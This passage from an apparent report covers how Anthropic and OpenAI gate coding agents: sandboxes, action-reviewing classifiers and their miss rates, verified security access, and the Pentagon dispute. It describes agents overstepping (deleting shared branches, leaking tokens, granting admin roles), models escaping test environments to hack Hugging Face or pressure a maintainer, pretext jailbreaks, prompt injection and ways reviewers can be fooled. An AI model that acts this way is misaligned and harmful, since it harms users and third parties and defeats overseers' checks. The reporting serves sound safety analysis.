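4. If the destination is new, Claude Code asks the user.

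The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent could send out any private file it could read, and without limits on which files it could change, it might alter the system to give itself internet access. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

A sandbox works the same way whether the agent is confused, following an attacker's instructions or following its user's. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by tricking an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A safeguard that compares actions with the user's wishes would have had little basis for blocking this, since the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have prevented the leak.

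These limits have gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that access to steal a user's files. Anthropic now checks that each request belongs to the user's session. The agent can also damage anything inside the sandbox, which for the furniture shop includes the website's code.

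The larger problem is that programmers often need an agent to do things outside the sandbox, such as downloading packages or updating a shared server. Each exception takes time to configure and weakens the isolation. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore wanted another way to handle actions a sandbox would block.

### A second model that judges proposed actions

Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced. It uses the same kind of classifier as Claude in Chrome to approve or block actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

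1. Claude proposes an action. If it only reads a file or edits one inside the project, it goes ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the list of actions Claude has taken or wants to take.
3. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If that judgment is to block, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.
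5. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier so that Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages to defend against prompt injection. A separate check scans that material and warns Claude if it looks suspicious. This leaves the classifier without some useful facts. If Claude tries to cancel a particular job on a server, for example, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up.

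OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026 but kept the sandbox as the first layer. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the second model examines only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. This reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier, including tool results and the messages Codex shows the user. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does.

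Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox and requested review for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases, and in the other three it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have had to answer all 720 requests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans on August 14, 2026. The company says that by November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. But sessions still start in Manual mode at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users and administrators can write rules that require human approval for particular actions in any mode.

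### How often the second model is wrong

A reviewer can block an action that was fine (a false alarm) or approve one that wasn't (a miss). Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for their own products. The most detailed independent test is in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which covers Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

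| Tested by | Actions in the test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | 0.4% | |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | | 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial cases of Codex overstepping | | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial prompt injection attacks | | 0.7% |
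| Yang and colleagues | Server and code maintenance, ordinary requests | 10–37% | 54–93% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same actions, with the permitted scope spelled out | 2–3% | 8–26% |

The miss rates apply only to actions that should have been blocked, which are rare, so a 17% rate doesn't mean that 17% of sessions end in an accident. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured it on the original classifier, and the default model has changed since then.

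In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have told Claude to clean up a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

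OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of a set of real requests to leave the sandbox, all of which users had approved. This suggests that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would allow. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because users who click without reading will have approved some bad requests too. The 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers three types of attack. Adding others, including destructive deletions and data tampering, raises it to 9.8%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter.

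Yang and colleagues found far more misses because their cases were less obvious. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files from a certain range of projects. The agent tried to delete some that belonged to a colleague, and the checker approved the deletion. The user had not said to leave other people's files alone. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read.

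The checkers had no way of knowing the rules, so it is a little unfair to call these misses errors of judgment. But real users also leave a lot unsaid, and a programmer who read the prompt would have recognized her colleague's name. Stronger checking models didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and reran the maintenance tasks, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The samples were small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, but the effect of adding one sentence was large.

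Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One was a publishing tool that also overwrote part of the program's source code, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. A person reading the commands would probably have approved both. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer what changed. With this evidence, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

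Anthropic has also paid for outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, created artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The benefit of a reviewer was easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test.

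### Accidents and the rules that followed

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, Claude misunderstood an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In another, it copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic blames all three on overeagerness, meaning Claude was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

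In one example adapted from the log, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches," and Claude finds the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Auto mode should block the command because the request was vague and the deletion can't easily be undone. By default, it also blocks changes to live databases and the deletion of resources that Claude didn't create and the user didn't name.

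Anthropic has published three later cases in which auto mode stopped Claude:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control.

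These examples show why a shared system needs more protection than a folder of code, but Anthropic chose them, so they don't show how often auto mode works. Anthropic has since given the classifier enough information to check whether a code repository is public before Claude sends anything there, and whether a command would destroy work that the programmer hasn't saved to the project's history. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

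### Logs and reversal

If nobody approves a step in advance, someone may still need to find out what happened or undo it. Version control software, which stores earlier versions of a project, already makes it easy for programmers to reverse a bad edit. Anthropic gives this as a reason for letting Claude edit project files without review. OpenAI recommends Codex's usual preset only in folders under version control and suggests read-only mode elsewhere. Codex also protects the folder that holds the project's history, so by default the agent can't alter the record needed to undo its own work.

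Version control can't restore a deleted customer database or make a leaked password secret again, so the actions most important to stop beforehand are usually those that affect things outside the project folder.

Logs help explain what an agent did and why. OpenAI (2026) describes recording users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections when its own staff use Codex. Ordinary security software can report that a program changed a file, but not what the user had asked for. At OpenAI, another AI agent reads the Codex logs after an alert and passes its analysis to the security team. Codex's log export is off by default, so other companies have to turn it on.

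Isolation can make monitoring harder. Corporate security teams complained to Anthropic that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Claude Cowork ran. Anthropic now lets them retrieve logs afterward, but acknowledges this isn't the same as watching live.

### Whether fewer prompts are safer

Anthropic's experiment provides the strongest case for removing approval prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6% and caused many interruptions.

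Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so they might have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

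Both comparisons are with typical users, many of whom weren't paying attention. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it acknowledged that the 17% miss rate was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Five months later it made auto mode the default for new sessions. People who had already chosen another default could keep it, but careful users who had left Claude Code in its original mode had to switch back. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

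Hightower (2026), who writes about software engineering, wrote that a firm whose security rules require a developer to approve each action lost that safeguard on August 14 unless someone changed the settings. The classifier may do better than a tired developer, but it enforces Anthropic's default rules until the firm adds its own.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also warn that the company's reviewer isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They still want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could happen as soon as late 2026.

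People still review what agents produce. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro let Claude work in auto mode and then review a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. By default, auto mode also blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. This follows much of OpenAI's original advice about reviewing generated code, but a person reviews the work once instead of approving every step. A pull request doesn't list the commands the agent ran, though, so the shop's programmer could approve a good fix for the delivery charge without learning that the agent had also deleted a colleague's files.

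## 2025–2026: Rules on misuse of agents and access for verified security users

The accidents in Anthropic's log happened while Claude was helping users, but some customers want to cause harm. An agent that works for hours without approval is as useful to a criminal as to a programmer. In 2025, providers began to describe in their rules and guidance how people might misuse agents for fraud, spying and hacking. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling agents that search software for security flaws, as hackers do.

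### How the rules came to name agents

The usage policy Anthropic published in June 2024 put its ban on breaking into computer systems under a heading about privacy and identity. A version that took effect on September 15, 2025, gave the subject its own section, "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems," according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

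Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives the rapid progress of agents as the reason for tightening this part of its policy. Anthropic had released Claude Code and computer use, and its models powered many of the leading coding agents. The company wrote that these capabilities brought new risks, including "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks," which it had described in its first threat report that March. The update also changed its rules on high-risk uses.

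Alongside the policy, Anthropic published a help article with examples for agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* tells users not to use agents for:

- surveillance, such as tracking someone's movements without notice or consent
- harmful content, such as websites that imitate real ones
- scaled abuse, such as running many accounts to avoid detection, manipulating online polls or flooding a crisis helpline with spam
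- unauthorized access to systems, such as installing monitoring software or using another person's saved password

The last group also covers "unauthorized, illegal, or fraudulent financial transactions," with brokerage and investment advice as examples. Those examples suggest that "unauthorized" includes doing business without a license, as well as spending someone's money without permission.

Anthropic presents all this as an illustration of its existing policy, and most of it would have been against the rules for a person using a chatbot. Agents make the biggest difference to scaled abuse. An employee of the furniture shop could write a few fake reviews of its lamps by hand, but an agent could open 50 accounts and post from all of them.

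Human approval wouldn't make any of this acceptable. The article also sets no limit on how long an agent may run or how many steps it may take alone, so an agent may test the shop's own website all night. The rule depends much more on whether the people affected have given permission than on whether anyone is supervising the agent.

The current policy adds that users are responsible for making sure their agents comply, including when the agents act through browsers and connected systems. Read literally, this covers accidents, so a programmer who only asked her agent to fix a delivery charge would break the policy if it got into someone else's server.

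OpenAI had already published guidance for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but its usage policy covers hacking more briefly. The policy bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property," wording that did not change between October 2025 and November 2026. It also bans "unsolicited safety testing."

### Searching for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in, and an exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of one. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission, and many run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Testers and criminals do much of the same work, so if the shop's programmer asks an agent to look for ways into the shop's website, her request may be identical to one from somebody planning to steal its customers' card numbers.

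Anthropic allowed the legitimate version of this work before it had a verification program. When it announced the 2025 rules, it said it would continue to support uses such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. In the policy that took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, the section's heading gained the words "Without Authorization." The section now explicitly exempts lawful research, testing and tool development if users own or operate the system, have the owner's authorization, or are working under a bug bounty program or a published policy for reporting flaws. It directs users to a Cyber Verification Program for work that Anthropic's automatic safeguards block.

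Anthropic's newer models had filters that could stop even authorized work, which was a larger change than the change to the permission itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests, so a penetration tester could use it without special approval. By the summer of 2026, the same tester needed approval to use the full abilities of Anthropic's strongest model.

Providers added these controls because the models were improving quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company's newest security model found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities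 in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws, and the software's owners fixed them.

Both companies now sell this ability. Anthropic's Claude Code Security scans a company's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. OpenAI's security suite, Daybreak, launched in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). One of its tools scans code continuously, investigates what it finds and prepares fixes for review. Another carries out authorized security tests. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits to use the suite, which its *Daybreak* promotes as keeping "trusted access and action under human control." People review the fixes that the code-scanning tools propose but don't have to approve each step of the search, much as programmers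 review a coding agent's pull request.

### One model, two versions

Under verified access, a provider lets a customer use a restricted ability after checking who the customer is and what the work is for. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams and companies that maintain critical software, through a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing members. A separate classifier can stop Fable from answering requests for help with cybersecurity. At the June launch, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these blocked requests instead, and the user received a notice. Mythos did not have this block.

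Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate is probably higher for security professionals, since that figure includes everyone who uses Fable to write reports or plan software.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method for bypassing safeguards on many kinds of request, and found none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward one in a short initial trial. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them. To help catch them, it keeps traffic from Fable, Mythos and similarly capable models for 30 days, even for business customers, and says it won't train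 new models on that data.

The same division applies to the current versions, which Anthropic released on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer the model to all users.

### Who gets access, and what Anthropic asks for

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

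| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| What applicants provide | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of security expertise, staff background checks and tighter network controls | Also proof that they may test such systems |
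| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for verified security access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Anthropic tells security applicants that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, whereas OpenAI asked developers for one in 2021 when they wanted to launch an application.

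Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service until it stops working. In the October version of the page, Anthropic also explains why it may turn an organization down. It considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

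The program has expanded quickly. In April, only companies that Anthropic had selected could use a Mythos model. By October, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan could apply for access and might get an answer within days. The individual tier still blocks the most offensive work, so access has widened less than this change suggests.

Anthropic can verify a passport or a business registration, but it takes the organization's word for some other things, including its background checks. Company and government red teams, the staff who simulate attacks, must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This keeps a human decision in the process, but that one decision covers a whole test, in which the agent may take thousands of steps. Anthropic also can't easily check whether anyone gave that approval, a long-standing problem in enforcing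 human review.

Approval normally covers only an organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply separately for each service, and its staff must review the finished work before the client receives it. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This process is a lot like OpenAI's old production review, but it covers one dangerous specialty instead of every application.

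### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak. On August 10, it divided access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for security testing and vulnerability research with specialized models. Only organizations can apply for Red. Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and the kind of screening that banks use for new customers. Individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, so a thief with only their password can't use the account.

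*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced offensive work under different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red access, completed 95.0%.

Blue made so little difference because OpenAI has two layers of protection. Blue removes the outer filters, but the general-purpose model has also learned to refuse such requests. OpenAI trained the specialized model to accept them. An individual who passes the ID check therefore gets help with defense but very little with attacks. The test measured whether the models would answer, so it doesn't show how many attackers the checks keep out.

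OpenAI has become stricter with its newest models. By late November, it applied its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 even for Blue users, and GPT-6 Cyber required approval in addition to Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limited release of GPT-6 Cyber to concern that malicious users could greatly strengthen cyberattacks with it. Approved users also have to turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default.

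Daybreak members must accept a separate policy that bans security work done with malicious intent, without authorization, or "in excess of granted authorization." The last phrase matters for agents because a tester may have permission to examine only one server, and the agent may find a way from it into ten others.

The checks sometimes fail. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after discovering a technical error in its verification process, and asked those affected to reapply. *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for businesses, states that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

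### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code in a spying operation that targeted about 30 organizations and breached a small number of them. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

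Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, the month its new cybersecurity rules took effect. The policy gave it clear grounds for banning the accounts but hadn't deterred the attackers. A requirement for human approval wouldn't have helped either, because the spies were making the important decisions themselves.

The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defenses. Their deception is a strong argument for checking identity. A model can't tell from the conversation alone whether such a claim is true, but a provider that asks for a business registration and evidence of past work has something to check. A state-backed group might be able to forge or steal these, but that would take more effort than making a false claim in a prompt.

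### The test incidents of 2026

In the incidents of the following summer, the people running the agents were not trying to harm anyone. OpenAI's models escaped from its internal test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large website where developers share AI models and code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, according to two OpenAI employees, the agents had created a message board where they left information about vulnerabilities. OpenAI was still investigating when it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it said was not involved in the attack.

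In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a replay of the scenario in which researchers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This information did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

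After incidents of its own, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, as well as its internal tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* lists the controls the company then added. Test instructions now state the boundaries explicitly, staff verify that the sandbox is isolated, and automated systems watch for attempts to leave the sandbox and can end the test before an unauthorized action happens.

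The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it is on sale but would have little power over it while its developer tests it with the safeguards off.

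### Checking identity or limiting the agent

According to Botcrawl's summary, OpenAI justifies verified access by arguing that risk depends on who uses a system and how, as well as on what the model can do. A filter that treats everyone alike either helps some attackers or obstructs many defenders. OpenAI also expects attackers to use AI at great speed and scale, and wants defenders to have the strongest models first.

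When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organizations using its API in 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that they verified the organization and not each user, and that preventing misuse also required profiling users. The security programs have since moved toward this by monitoring what approved members do. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program to the way banks screen customers and then watch for unusual activity, but finds it unclear whether the company was acting out of concern for safety or to avoid liability for future attacks.

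Monitoring has drawbacks for the people it covers. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Researchers objected that they would be training a competitor. OpenAI then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. The issue is especially important to security researchers because their sessions may contain unfixed flaws.

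The more serious weakness is that an identity check vets the customer and not the agent, whose behavior was the problem in the summer's incidents. Any verification program would have approved the UK institute, which is about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could hope to find, and OpenAI's staff, who were using their own company's models. Verified access may even increase this kind of risk, because it gives honest people models with fewer safeguards and encourages them to use those models for hacking.

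The main alternative is to restrict where the agent can work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes confining offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, and transferring what they learn to agents that can only defend. This would limit the damage from a confused agent as well as from a malicious user. But it assumes that the range will contain the agents, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment. It also doesn't suit a penetration tester checking whether a client's live website is secure, because that work requires trusting someone with an agent outside the range.

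OpenAI uses both approaches, which address different problems. It encourages Daybreak customers to let Auto-review check risky actions instead of giving Codex full access to their computers. It also recommends sandboxes, a written scope for each job, and human oversight for higher-risk work. The identity check is compulsory but these measures are mostly optional, so a verified customer can still run an agent with few limits. For preventing the kind of accident that happened in 2026, it seems more important to require the limits than the identity check, though OpenAI would have trouble enforcing a sandbox on a customer's own network.

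OpenAI is also trying to build the limits into the model. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set," partly through a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. This could help, but training on one escape may not teach the model to recognize the next. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions, which makes limits outside the model more important.

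## 2024–2026: Military use and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Unlike most customers, a government can often negotiate its own version of a usage policy. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allowed more military work. The disagreement then narrowed to a few uses, above all letting a model select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. This led to a court case between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which now calls itself the Department of War.

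### How the wording changed

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm," and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare," as The Intercept (2024) reported. Read literally, "military and warfare" covered even non-combat work such as an army's payroll. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it wasn't clear whether the old policy allowed such projects, and that the revision was meant to provide clarity. The new policy dropped "military and warfare," but customers still could not harm people or "develop or use weapons."

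The explanation is believable, but an exception for cybersecurity would have allowed the DARPA work. Deleting the whole phrase also allowed logistics, planning and intelligence work.

Anthropic kept its public bans but wrote an exception for governments. Its June 2024 policy barred customers from producing or designing weapons and from using Claude for "battlefield management applications." But Anthropic could sign a contract with a government customer to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It justified the exception in general terms, as a balance between "enabling beneficial uses and mitigating potential harms."

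Anthropic's public ban has become more specific and now prohibits putting weapons on drones and software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement." The ban applies to a private drone company even if a person approves every shot, but a government can still negotiate an exception.

In February 2025, Google removed a 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons from its AI principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued at the time that democracies should lead AI development. The pledge had covered Google's own projects, so removing it didn't automatically change what customers could do with Google's models.

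### The terms Anthropic had already given the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That version had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare."

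The second prohibition seems to allow lethal operations in which a person makes the decision. For weapons, it therefore worked much like a requirement to keep a human in the loop.

For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

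That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for the two prohibited purposes. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

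### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

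Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

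Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In March, a California judge temporarily blocked the broader government ban. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The appeals court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

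The two courts later reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently.

| | Law passed in 2010 | Law passed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation set aside | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
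| Free speech claim | The government unlawfully retaliated | No link between Anthropic's speech and the designation |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, without first giving the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had originally warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By August, the Pentagon had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. The court considered a real fear of sabotage inconsistent with the Pentagon's continued negotiations and the government's later work with Anthropic on Mythos. But it said the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

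The appeals court held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it shapes the behavior of each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

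The majority relied on the timeline when it addressed free speech, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had kept giving Anthropic work during the years the company campaigned for AI safety, and acted only when the company rejected the contract term.

The timeline is fairly good evidence that the contract started the dispute, though it doesn't explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract. The argument about new versions is weaker because it applies to every AI provider. The Pentagon and its cloud companies also test each new Claude model before approving it. They might miss an unusual refusal, but they could miss one in a competitor's model too.

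Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. As of November 20, the designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do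 for it. After the California ruling, Axios expected the government to appeal that decision as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Whether a supplier should set the limits

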